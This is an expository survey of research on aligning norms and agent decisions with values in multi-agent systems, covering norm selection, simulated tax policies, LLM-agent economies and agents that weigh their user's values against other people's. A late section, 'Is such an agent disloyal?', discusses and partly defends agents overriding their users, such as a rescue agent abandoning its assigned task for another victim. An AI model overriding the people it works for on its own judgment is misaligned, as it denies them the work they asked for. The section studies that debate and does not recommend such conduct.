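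Suppose the country prefers free movement to safety. The 2018 method would give free movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Free crossing would score 2, but a passport rule, a security check and a customs form would together score 3. The method would choose the three safety norms even though safety is the less preferred value, because more of the candidate norms serve it. *Value-aligned AI*, a later comparison of the two approaches by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, calls these "mediocre norms" and argues that any method that adds up utilities risks choosing them.

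The qualitative method ranks individual norms before it ranks norm systems. A norm that promotes the most preferred value ranks above any norm that does not, and lower values matter only when norms tie on the higher ones. The method then counts how many norms each system contains from each rank and compares the counts from the top rank down, moving to the next rank only to break a tie. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and the three safety norms have (0, 3), so free crossing ranks higher because it has more norms in the top rank.

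The computer still uses numbers to find the answer. In the airport example, it gives free crossing a weight of 7 and each safety norm a weight of 1, so all six safety norms together cannot outweigh free crossing. The paper proves that weights of this kind always lead to the same choice as the ranking.

The decision-maker no longer has to invent degrees of promotion, but the method can no longer make trade-offs. In the litter game, it would rank the two clean-up obligations equally because both promote civility, even though cleaning up everything in sight takes longer. At the airport, it would drop every security measure for the sake of free movement, even if the measures delayed travellers by only a minute. It also leaves out demotion, so it doesn't account for the harm that free crossing might do to safety. According to the later comparison, decision-makers could use labels for several degrees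 of promotion and demotion.

Having more norms on the list is also an advantage when values are tied. If the country cares equally about free movement and safety, all seven norms rank equally and the method picks the larger set, so it selects the three safety norms. Someone drafting the candidates could exploit this by splitting one rule into several. The method assumes that every candidate is beneficial and that adding another always improves the system, but travellers might well prefer fewer rules.

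In their comparison, Serramia and colleagues favour the qualitative approach, though the 2023 method uses numerical degrees again. The qualitative approach makes most sense when people would not trade the first value for any amount of the second. That may be true of a basic right, but probably not of civility and timeliness.

### Where the judgements could come from

The 2023 paper acknowledges that its method also assumes someone already knows the society's value system and has a list of candidate norms. If norms emerge from people's behavior rather than being chosen by a designer, the method can only measure how well those norms fit the values.

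More recent work could supply some of the missing information. In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a program to learn the values of Swiss train travellers. The program uses a general definition in which people can rank any set of things, in principle including norms, by how well they serve a value. Someone would still have to collect people's comparisons of norms, which are harder to obtain than choices between train routes.

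Another possible source is practitioners' judgements of particular cases. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that is compiling patient cases. Each case records the patient's condition, an action and how the condition changed afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four values from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. An algorithm will then search for formulas that reproduce their answers. The doctors' judgements would have a firmer basis than numbers a designer makes up, but patients may have a different idea of what respects their autonomy.

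In their 2026 research agenda, Ajmeri and colleagues write that the field still lacks measures of how far norms promote or demote values. The 2023 method does compute this, but from judgements that someone supplies in advance, not from what happens once the norm is in force. Ajmeri and colleagues also call for measures of misalignment that account for minority values as well as majority ones. Such a measure could show a policymaker that a ban on adoption fits the average respondent's values but conflicts badly with those of the couples it affects.

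A norm's score under the 2023 method also stays the same if everyone ignores the norm, which is one reason other researchers simulate the effects of norms before choosing which to adopt.

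## How can norms be tuned by simulating their results?

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) treat a norm as aligned with a value if it leads to states of the world that people prefer under that value. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which both earn the same. For each step from one state to the next, a person has a preference between −1 and 1, which is positive if the new state is better under that value. The norm's alignment is the average of these preferences over all the steps that could occur under it, or in practice over a random sample.

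Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 0, 3 and 5 from gains of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. They gave one player four attitudes to equality, ranging from caring only about the gap between the players to caring only about his own gains. When either player always made the same choice, the progressive tax was best for someone who cared only about the gap. It was never better than no tax for someone who cared only about his own gains.

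The measure also depends on what a preference leaves out. Under the progressive tax, two players who cooperate keep 3 each, the same as if they had both defected, and nobody receives the revenue. Someone who looks only at the gap between the players does not count this loss.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the same formula to a driverless car. Because the formula measures change rather than the state itself, a norm to always drive slowly scores 0 for safety, even though it keeps the car safe. A norm to drive fast when the car is safe scores about −0.22. The formula correctly ranks driving slowly above driving fast, but it would also give 0 to a norm that had no effect on a safe car.

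### A tax system with twelve numbers to set

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score the final state instead. For each value *v*, a function *f*ᵥ gives every state a score from −1, if the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The alignment of a set of norms *N* is the expected score of the state in which the system ends up:

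alignment(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*ᵥ(final state under *N*)]

This measure is closer to the earlier one than it looks. If a person's preference for each step is the rise in the score, the intermediate scores cancel out and only the first and last states matter.

The norms contain numbers, such as tax rates, and a program searches for the numbers that produce the highest alignment. The designer chooses the norms in advance, whereas Serramia and colleagues select norms from a list of candidates.

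In the example, 200 agents stand for taxpayers. Their starting wealth is random, between 0 and 100, and at every step the program sorts them into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying. There are four norms:

- Each group pays a set fraction of its wealth into a common fund.
- The fund grows by 5 per cent, and each group receives a set share of it.
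- The government catches each evader with a set probability, which cannot exceed 50 per cent.
- An evader whom the government catches pays the tax plus a fine, which is a set fraction of their wealth.

The values are equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. Fairness is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

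The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random settings of the twelve numbers, simulates 500 paths of ten steps under each, and averages the final scores. It then blends the numbers of high-scoring settings to make new ones, keeps the five best from the previous round, and repeats.

### What the best norms for one value do to another

Montes and Sierra ran four searches. One maximized equality, one maximized fairness, and one maximized the product of the two scores (with a minus sign if both are negative). The fourth maximized whichever of the two scores was lower.

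| Norms tuned for | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Worse-served value | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| *No taxes or fines* | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |

Under the norms tuned for equality, the government taxes each group's wealth at between 20 and 35 per cent at every step and shares out the fund fairly evenly. This brings the law-abiding agents close together in wealth. But evaders who aren't caught keep all their wealth and also receive a share of the fund, so most evaders end up among the richest agents, which the 0.95 alone does not show.

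Montes and Sierra therefore measure how compatible values are under a given set of norms. Two values are compatible to degree *d* if the norms have an alignment of at least *d* with each. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the norms tuned for equality, but to degree 0.60 under those tuned for fairness. The fourth search looks for the norms that maximise

minᵥ alignment(*N*, *v*)

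and reaches 0.74 on both values. This resembles the egalitarian way of combining value systems, except that it protects the worst-served value rather than the person furthest from the consensus.

It is not obviously the best compromise. Compared with the norms tuned for the combined score, it gains 0.03 on equality but loses 0.14 on fairness, and Montes and Sierra concede that one could see little improvement. It also splits the agents into two classes, those with less than 50 units of wealth and those with more, and all the evaders are in the lower class. People who value equality because they dislike class divisions might well prefer a different result.

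The combined score multiplies equality by fairness, so the search can sometimes improve it by making the agents less equal. When equality is positive and fairness is negative, lowering equality moves the product closer to zero, which raises the score.

### How much each norm contributes

To find out which norms are responsible for a result, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Here the team is the set of norms and the winnings are the improvement in alignment. The contribution of norm *i* is

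φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [alignment(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − alignment(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of norms and the sum covers every set *S* of the other norms, including the empty set. This amounts to introducing the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much alignment changes when norm *i* arrives. With four norms there are 24 orders. In six of them norm *i* comes first, so the empty set has a weight of 6/24.

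The calculation needs a baseline because a tax system can't be simulated without a rule for sharing out the fund. Removing a norm means resetting its numbers to the baseline, in which nobody pays tax, each group receives a fifth of the fund, and the government catches and fines nobody. The norms' contributions should add up to the tuned norms' alignment minus the baseline's, which for equality is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

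| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The fairness column is the most useful to a designer. The rule for sharing out the fund does as much to push evaders into the poorest group as catching or fining them does. Because that rule applies to everyone, the norms may be hurting other people too.

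The other columns are easy to misread. For equality, the sharing rule's contribution is close to zero, but this shows only that the tuned shares do little better than equal ones, because the baseline already gives each group an equal share. Montes and Sierra infer from it that collecting the taxes is what narrows the gap in wealth. They recommend a baseline that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged, but that doesn't determine how the baseline should share the fund. With no taxes or fines there is nothing to share out, so a baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also leave everyone's wealth unchanged. Measured against that baseline, the sharing rule's contribution would probably be much larger.

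A norm with a contribution of zero can also have large effects that cancel out. Montes and Sierra prove that if adding a norm never lowers alignment, a norm with zero contribution has no effect. Their check shows that this condition fails for the combined score, so the designer should not scrap the tax rates just because their contribution is 0.00.

### Who decides what fairness means?

An alignment of 0.93 with fairness means that about 96 per cent of evaders finish in the poorest group, which many people would not call fair. The score does not measure whether the punishment is proportionate, how much unpaid tax the government recovers, or what happens to anyone else.

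The norms tuned for fairness also do serious harm to people who pay their taxes. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members of the group have always paid. The norms give this group 2 per cent of the fund, although it makes up 20 per cent of the population. They keep money from the whole group so that the evaders in it cannot recover. Montes and Sierra note that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, but the fairness score does not penalise this.

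The score also treats all evaders outside the poorest group the same, so an evader in the second-poorest group counts the same as the richest agent in the model. This is why the norms tuned for equality, which leave most evaders among the richest, score better on fairness than having no taxes or fines.

In the 2021 paper, each person had their own preferences between states. Montes and Sierra instead give the designer complete control over what each value means. This simplifies the search but leaves out the disagreements seen in the prisoner's dilemma example. A designer could ask taxpayers what they consider fair, run one search for each common answer, and show them the results. Some taxpayers might change their definition of fairness after seeing who ended up poor.

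### Judging acts and judging results

Serramia and colleagues score a norm by how praiseworthy it is to do or skip the act it regulates. Montes and Sierra call this approach deontological, meaning it does not depend on consequences, and describe their own as consequentialist because they judge norms by the states those norms bring about.

The approaches differ most clearly when people ignore a norm, because its act-based score doesn't change. If nurses skip the required briefing on busy nights, a simulation that included those nights would show that the norm improves safety less than its authors hoped.

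Judging acts has an advantage over judging outcomes when a value concerns how people treat each other. Suppose nurses could keep patients calm during a transfer by lying about where the patients are going. If the model records only whether patients arrive safely and calmly, a norm requiring the lie would score well. The designer could add the number of lies to the state and count them against the norm, but that requires judging the act of lying to be wrong.

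Results also depend on when the outcome is scored. In the tax model, an agent could lose almost everything at the third step and recover by the tenth, and the final score would not show it. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead average the scores of all the states in the simulation, or take the lowest score.

Unlike an act-based score, which needs only people's opinions, a result-based score needs a model of how they will behave. If the model is poor, the opinions may be the better guide.

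### Groups with different values

The tax model in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) has groups with different values. The government values equality and the middle group values fairness. The richest group wants a large share of all wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The second-poorest group is assigned no value of its own, so that the researchers can see how the others' values affect it.

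Their search returns a Pareto front instead of combining the values into one score. The front is made up of the sets of norms that the search cannot improve for one value without doing worse on another. This rules out wasteful norms, but the front can still include terrible ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues report that the option that best serves the richest group's value leaves that group with 99.9 per cent of all wealth and taxes the poorest group at 98 per cent. It is on the front because any change that helped someone else would slightly reduce the richest group's share.

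The agents then vote to choose one option from the front, but they vote according to a norm rather than their values. Each agent randomly picks a norm to prioritise and supports the option with the highest number for it. As the paper describes the procedure, an agent that prioritises tax rates votes for a high rate on its own group. The winning option taxes the poorest group at 71 per cent and the second-poorest at 12 per cent, although the poorest group valued only a low tax rate.

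Riad and colleagues also report a version with only equality and fairness, which scores 0.86 and 0.80 respectively. They present it as an improvement on Montes and Sierra, but the two sets of results are not comparable, because the shares of the fund in this solution add up to 276 per cent and the government catches 92 per cent of evaders, above the model's limit of 50 per cent.

### When people respond to the norms

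The agents in Montes and Sierra's simulation never change their behaviour. Montes and Sierra kept them simple to focus the example on the search, and their method also works with agents that make decisions. Under the norms tuned for the combined score, the poorest group pays 2 per cent of its wealth at each step and the next group pays 79 per cent, which would give real taxpayers near the boundary a strong reason to hide some money or stay poor.

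Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people adjust to it. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) respond by simulating workers who adjust to new tax rates. A language model plays up to 100 workers, who choose how many hours to work. Each has an income based on US census data and a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The same model also plays a planner, which proposes tax rates and tries to raise a welfare score that gives more weight to people on low incomes.

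The planner has to wait for the workers' behaviour to settle before it evaluates a tax. When it changed the rates every 16 steps, it reached about 65 per cent of the best welfare score, compared with 90 per cent when it waited 128 steps. In the version with US tax brackets, its rates produced a welfare score 93 per cent higher than the actual federal rates did.

Letting simulated people respond to a policy can also change why it works. *ADAGE* (2025) simulates an economy in which households adapt while a program searches for the best tax policy. Welfare improved because the households worked less, which a model with fixed working hours could not have shown.

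The best-performing tax policy differs between simulations. Karten and colleagues found that their planner did worse than a standard method by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to how strongly incomes respond to tax. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its own language-model planner did better than Saez's method in a different simulated economy.

It is also uncertain how well language models stand in for people. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which survey answers from a language model matched broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. Too little variation is a particular problem for choosing norms by their effect on stakeholders, because the simulation would miss people with unusual needs.

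### Searching for the wording of rules

Language models also make it possible to search over rules in plain English instead of numbers. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six language-model agents on a grid, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. The same language model that played the agents also repeatedly rewrote their rules, and the search kept the versions with the highest "stability" score:

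stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

The winning rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for a set that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and 0.249 for rules requiring the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. The first of the winning rules was to deposit useful materials immediately. Agents under the winning rules spent less than 1 per cent of their actions on messages and other social activity, compared with 62 per cent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

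The name of the "stability" score is misleading, like that of fairness in the tax model. The simulation removes four of the six agents regardless of how well they cooperate, so survival was the same under all three sets of rules. Nearly all the difference in the score came from how much the agents produced.

Rules tuned to one situation can fail in another. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used a game in which agents put tokens into a shared pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally among them. With a multiplier of 1.5, the search produced rules that required agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who did not. These rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.380 for rules that the agents wrote and voted on. Niranjani and colleagues then reduced the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The tuned rules still required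 full contributions and scored 0.477, below both the agents' own rules (0.536) and no rules (0.513).

The comparison is a little unfair to the search, because the voting agents knew the new multiplier and nobody reran the search. But real institutions often keep rules after conditions change. The agents' own rules had a different weakness, because none of the 30 groups across three games proposed punishment. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with tuned rules and letting the participants amend them.

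Simulations can help people who write rules even when nobody trusts the results as forecasts. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes how researchers worked with emergency planners to simulate a large campus gathering, eventually with 13,000 agents. The planners used the simulation to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. It also helped them put unstated practical knowledge into words.

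## How does an agent act when its user's values conflict with other people's?

Even carefully chosen norms leave some cases open. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2023), in *Ethics in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a library that forbids visitors to answer phone calls in its silent reading area. A visitor who lets her phone ring loudly without answering it has not broken this rule. Norms can also conflict. If a visitor has promised to answer whenever her mother calls, she cannot keep both the promise and the library's rule when her mother calls her there. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, consider such conflicts usual in everyday life. They argue that handling them acceptably requires understanding why each norm applies and why breaking one of them was right.

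Sometimes there is a good reason to break a norm. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, looked for such reasons in court cases. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. Singh and Singh evaluate a reason with three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a collision, the tests are whether a collision was really imminent, whether the car's software judged that it was, and whether the manoeuvre was wise given the other traffic.

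One proposed reason for an agent to depart from a norm is to promote the values of the person it serves. For example, a self-driving car might drive at night with its headlights off so that neighbours cannot see when its passenger comes home. This gives the passenger some privacy but makes the road less safe for cyclists. An agent that can depart from norms therefore needs a way to weigh its user's values against those of the other people it affects.

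### What the agent has to represent

In the model of Murukannaiah and colleagues, an agent combines information about its user with information about the system. The user information covers goals, beliefs, value preferences and ethical posture. The system information covers the context, the available actions, the norms, and the sanctions with which other people may reward or punish an action. For example, an agent might control the phone ringer of a user who wants to be reachable but also wants to work undisturbed. If a relative calls while the user is in a library, the library and the call are the context, and a sanction might be an angry look from someone at the next desk.

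An agent's individual ethical posture is how it responds to the value preferences of the people its actions affect. For example, it might consider only its user's preferences or give everyone's equal weight. The system also has an ethical posture, which guides how its designers write the norms, and a person who joins the system may not share it. Murukannaiah and colleagues set out a research agenda, so they do not specify how an agent should use these postures and preferences to decide what to do.

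### Should the phone ring?

Suppose the ringer agent scores each setting from 0 to 10 for the caller, for the callee, who is its user, and for the other library visitors:

| Setting | Caller | Callee | Visitors | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9 | 8 | 1 | **18** | 1 |
| Vibrate | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | **5** |
| Silent | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

An agent that serves only the callee lets the phone ring, and so does a utilitarian agent, which maximises the sum of everyone's scores. An agent that protects whoever is worst off makes the phone vibrate, because then nobody scores below 5.

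The sums depend on who counts as a separate person. The table treats the visitors as one party, but if two visitors each have these scores, the sums become 19 for ringing, 22 for vibrating and 23 for silence. The utilitarian agent would then silence the phone, while the agent that protects the worst-off would still choose vibration, regardless of the number of visitors.

Murukannaiah and colleagues also suggest a posture based on guilt, drawing on the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who modelled people's dislike of unequal outcomes. In a simplified version, the agent starts with the callee's score and subtracts *g* times the average amount by which the callee does better than the others:

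- ring: 8 − *g* × (0 + 7)/2 = 8 − 3.5*g*
- vibrate: 6 − *g* × (0 + 1)/2 = 6 − 0.5*g*
- silent: 4 − *g* × (3 + 0)/2 = 4 − 1.5*g*

The agent switches from ringing to vibrating once *g* exceeds two thirds. A user could therefore choose a point between pure selfishness and equal concern by setting this one number. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose a version in which the guilt would also depend on whether the agent had followed or broken a norm.

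### How Elessar chooses an action

Ajmeri and colleagues turned this general idea into a procedure in *Elessar*. In their example, Frank is visiting Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has committed to telling his mother, Grace, where he is when away from home, and Harold has prohibited him from sharing Harold's location publicly. Frank enjoys posting his location and likes the recognition it brings. His agent can share his location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

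The procedure adapts VIKOR, a method for choosing among options that do well on different criteria:

1. Score how well each action serves each value of each person. The scores take account of norms and likely sanctions. Each person also gives their values weights *w*.
2. For each value, find the best and worst scores among the available actions.
3. Calculate the loss on each value as *w* × (best − actual) / (best − worst). A value that scores the same under every action has no loss.
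4. Add up the losses for each action to get *S*. A low *S* is good for the group as a whole.
5. Take the largest single loss for each action as *R*. A low *R* means that no value suffers badly.
6. Combine the two, with *k* determining how much the total matters compared with the largest loss:

*Q* = *k* (*S* − *S*min) / (*S*max − *S*min) + (1 − *k*) (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and his other values 1 each. Frank gives pleasure and recognition 2 each, and privacy and security 1 each. With *k* at 0.5, the results are:

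| Share with | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | **2** | **0.17** |

Sharing with everyone has the smallest total loss, but sharing only with Grace ranks first because it has the lowest *Q*. It also satisfies both norms.

Finally, the agent checks whether the action with the lowest *Q* is a clear enough winner. It takes that action if it beats the runner-up by a set threshold, or if it also has the lowest *S* and *R*. Otherwise, the agent may pick any action whose *Q* is within the threshold of the lowest. Here the gap is 0.33, so with a threshold of 0.4 the agent could still share Harold's location with everyone, because Harold's prohibition affects the scores but does not rule out any action.

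Ajmeri and colleagues describe *R* as protecting the worst-off individual, but the formula takes the largest loss on a single value. When Frank shares only with Grace, he loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, for a total of 5, which is more than the 4 Harold loses under either alternative. A rule that minimised the largest total loss to any *person* would therefore rank this option last. The procedure gives more protection to someone who cares intensely about one thing than to someone with several moderate concerns.

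### Testing Elessar on location sharing

The data came from the survey of 58 students. They first answered questions about their attitude to privacy, then chose whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody in eight situations, such as studying in a library, being stuck in a hurricane or visiting a bar with a fake ID. They chose again after learning which values each choice would promote or harm. The researchers turned the answers into scores. A person's score was highest when an agent chose that person's preferred policy, and fell as the choice moved away from it.

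Ajmeri and colleagues then simulated 580 agents, each modelled on one of the students, as they moved between the eight places and met one another. They compared Elessar with agents that considered only their own user, agents that chose the most restrictive policy, and agents that chose the policy most of the people present preferred. The simulation measured the average experience, the lowest experience in each interaction, and fairness, which is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off people over a period is smaller. For a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, the results were:

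| Strategy | Average experience | Lowest experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | **1.305** | **−0.568** | **0.279** |
| User only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Erring on the side of privacy was the worst strategy on all three measures. One likely reason is that some people want others to know where they are, especially in a hurricane.

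The researchers repeated the test in three societies, where most people were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Elessar produced the highest minimum experience and the best fairness result in all three. In the casual society, majority voting produced a slightly higher average experience than Elessar (1.387 versus 1.383).

The comparison favours Elessar in two ways. Its agents try to keep the total loss and the largest loss small, which is close to what the experiment measures. They also know exactly what everyone present prefers, whereas a real agent would often have to guess what Harold thinks about being seen in Times Square. The simulation shows that the procedure can achieve its aim when agents have good information, but not how much of the advantage would remain if they had to guess.

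### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

When an agent breaks a norm, it can also explain why. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes an office where Alice wears a mask and Bella does not. Bella has eczema, which masks make worse, and she thinks the office is safe. Both women care about health, so Bella can give the low risk of infection as her reason and keep her skin condition private.

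The Exanna framework automates this choice. Each agent learns if-then rules about when to wear a mask and gives the conditions of the relevant rule as its reason. It leaves out private information unless that information relates to a value that it or the observer holds. The observer adds the stated facts to what it already knows and works out what it would do. It accepts the reason if it would have done what the first agent did.

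Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents during a pandemic, half of which valued only health and half only freedom. They compared Exanna agents with agents that revealed everything and agents that revealed their complete rules. Observers accepted 60 per cent of the reasons Exanna agents gave and 58 per cent of the others'. Average experience, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70 with Exanna, 0.59 when agents revealed everything and 0.62 when they revealed their rules. Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none. Exanna agents also departed slightly more often from their own goals, though the difference from the agents that revealed everything was not statistically significant.

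These results suggest that agents can say less without losing acceptance. The agents in all three societies gave reasons, so the results do not show that giving reasons is better than giving none. The agents could also recognise each other's values, which strangers in an office usually cannot do.

Choosing reasons to suit the listener also has a drawback. According to Tzeng and colleagues, an agent that values freedom will not mention the risk of infection to another agent that shares that value. The two may agree easily, but a third person could catch the disease because neither considered the risk.

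### Building moral principles into agents

Elessar and Exanna take people's values as given. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object that agents that learn from existing preferences or behaviour may reproduce injustices. Their method, RAWL·E, instead applies maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to whoever is worst off. A RAWL·E agent rewards itself when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent and penalises itself when it could have done so but did not.

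The test has four agents that gather berries, eat them and can throw them to one another. In one version, each agent has an allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An ordinary agent gets a reward of 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, plus or minus 0.4 depending on whether the action helps the worst-off agent. When a throw would help, throwing is worth 0.9 and eating 0.4.

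In the allotment version, RAWL·E lowered the Gini index of well-being from 0.20 to 0.10. Woodgate and colleagues measured well-being by how much longer an agent could survive on its health and berries. The worst-off agent's average well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the total for all agents rose from 51.50 to 59.80. However, neither the worst-off agent nor the group as a whole ate significantly more berries.

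RAWL·E agents also threw berries to struggling neighbours more often. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of agents adopt it. This is a descriptive norm, since no agent is entitled to a berry. The increase is unsurprising, because the researchers chose rewards that made sharing advantageous. The designers made a moral judgement about how much a user should give up for others when they set the reward at 0.4.

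One principle can have odd results on its own. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, therefore designed agents that pursue their own interests but also average the verdicts of three principles: utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism. They call the method PriENE and compared it with agents that followed one principle each:

| Agents | Inequality (Gini) | Berries of the worst-off agent | Total berries |
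|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | **79.51** |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | **3.23** | 65.82 |
| PriENE | **0.37** | 2.81 | 78.64 |

The combination did well on all three measures, but the results for the single principles are more surprising. Maximin agents left the worst-off agent hardly better off than egoists did, yet they collected more berries in total than utilitarian agents. This is possibly because the agents judge each step by whether it makes things better or worse, while the table shows final outcomes. A principle's name does not reliably predict what agents trained on it will achieve. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe the results as preliminary and do not report whether the differences are statistically significant.

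People also disagree about which principles to build in. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview of this research, counts 21 principles that computer scientists have implemented and warns that using a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Liao and colleagues' Jiminy advisor avoids this by letting each stakeholder bring their own ethical theory, but the software must still resolve conflicts between these theories.

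### Is such an agent disloyal?

People expect a lawyer or an accountant to be on their side, and may well expect the same of software that acts for them. In an example from *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a user sends an agent to rescue John. A utilitarian agent notices another victim, Sheila, rescues her instead, and misses John's deadline. In a milder case, a user named Frank could complain that an app keeps his holiday posts private because his uncle is shy.

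Singh, in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, holds that a responsible agent must accommodate its own user's wishes and, through other agents, the wishes of those agents' users. Human professionals also have duties to people other than their clients. Singh and Singh contrast two American cases. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected a therapist's notes on a client, a police officer who had killed someone. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a man killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his psychiatrist that he intended to. The psychiatrist had told the campus police but had not warned her or her parents, and California's Supreme Court allowed the parents' claim against the psychiatrist.

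These cases do not fully justify Elessar's approach of weighing everyone's values in every decision. In them, loyalty is the default, but it gives way when someone's life is in danger. A therapist does not weigh a client's confidences against a stranger's mild annoyance. The cases fit better with an agent that serves its user within limits set by norms. Harold's prohibition would then be a limit that only he could waive, and Frank's agent could ask Harold for consent.

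Another reply is that the ethical posture can be the user's own. If Frank wants to be considerate, an agent that ignores Harold is disloyal to Frank. This reply works for Murukannaiah and colleagues' agents, which represent their user's posture, but less well for RAWL·E, where the designers choose the principle. It also means that a selfish user gets a selfish agent unless norms restrain it.

Singh and Singh argue that justified departures from norms can increase trust, because they show benevolence and integrity better than blind obedience does. But the effect on trust depends on who benefits. A passenger may trust a car more after it crosses a solid line to save her, but less after it makes her late by helping a stranger. An agent should at least tell its user when it has put someone else first.

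Users may also gain from considerate agents because other people's agents will consider them in turn. Frank's agent restrains him when he is with Harold, but a friend's agent will restrain that friend for Frank's sake. In the mixed society, the average experience was about 6 per cent higher with Elessar than with agents that served only their users. However, all the agents in each simulated society used the same strategy, so the experiment does not show whether one person could do even better by switching to a selfish agent while everyone else's stayed considerate.

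Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. In their example, Frank would only need to claim that pleasure had a weight of 5 instead of 2. Sharing only with Grace would then have the highest *Q* and sharing with everyone the lowest, so the agent would publish Harold's location. Liao and colleagues see a similar risk in the Jiminy advisor, where a user who enters their norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest sanctions and guilt as remedies, but guilt works only on agents whose designers have built it in.

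## How are outcomes judged, and what happens when they fall short?

An agent can weigh everyone's values in every decision and still contribute to a result that nobody wanted. If a thousand considerate drivers each choose the quiet street past a school, it stops being quiet. Stakeholders therefore need a way to judge the system as a whole. Chopra and Singh offer a definition that compares outcomes directly with values:

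system *S* is ethical at time *t*, judged by values *V* ⇔ the outcomes of *S* at *t* align with *V*

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". The definition does not mention norms. Norms guide what people and their agents do, but a system can fail this test even if everyone obeys the norms.

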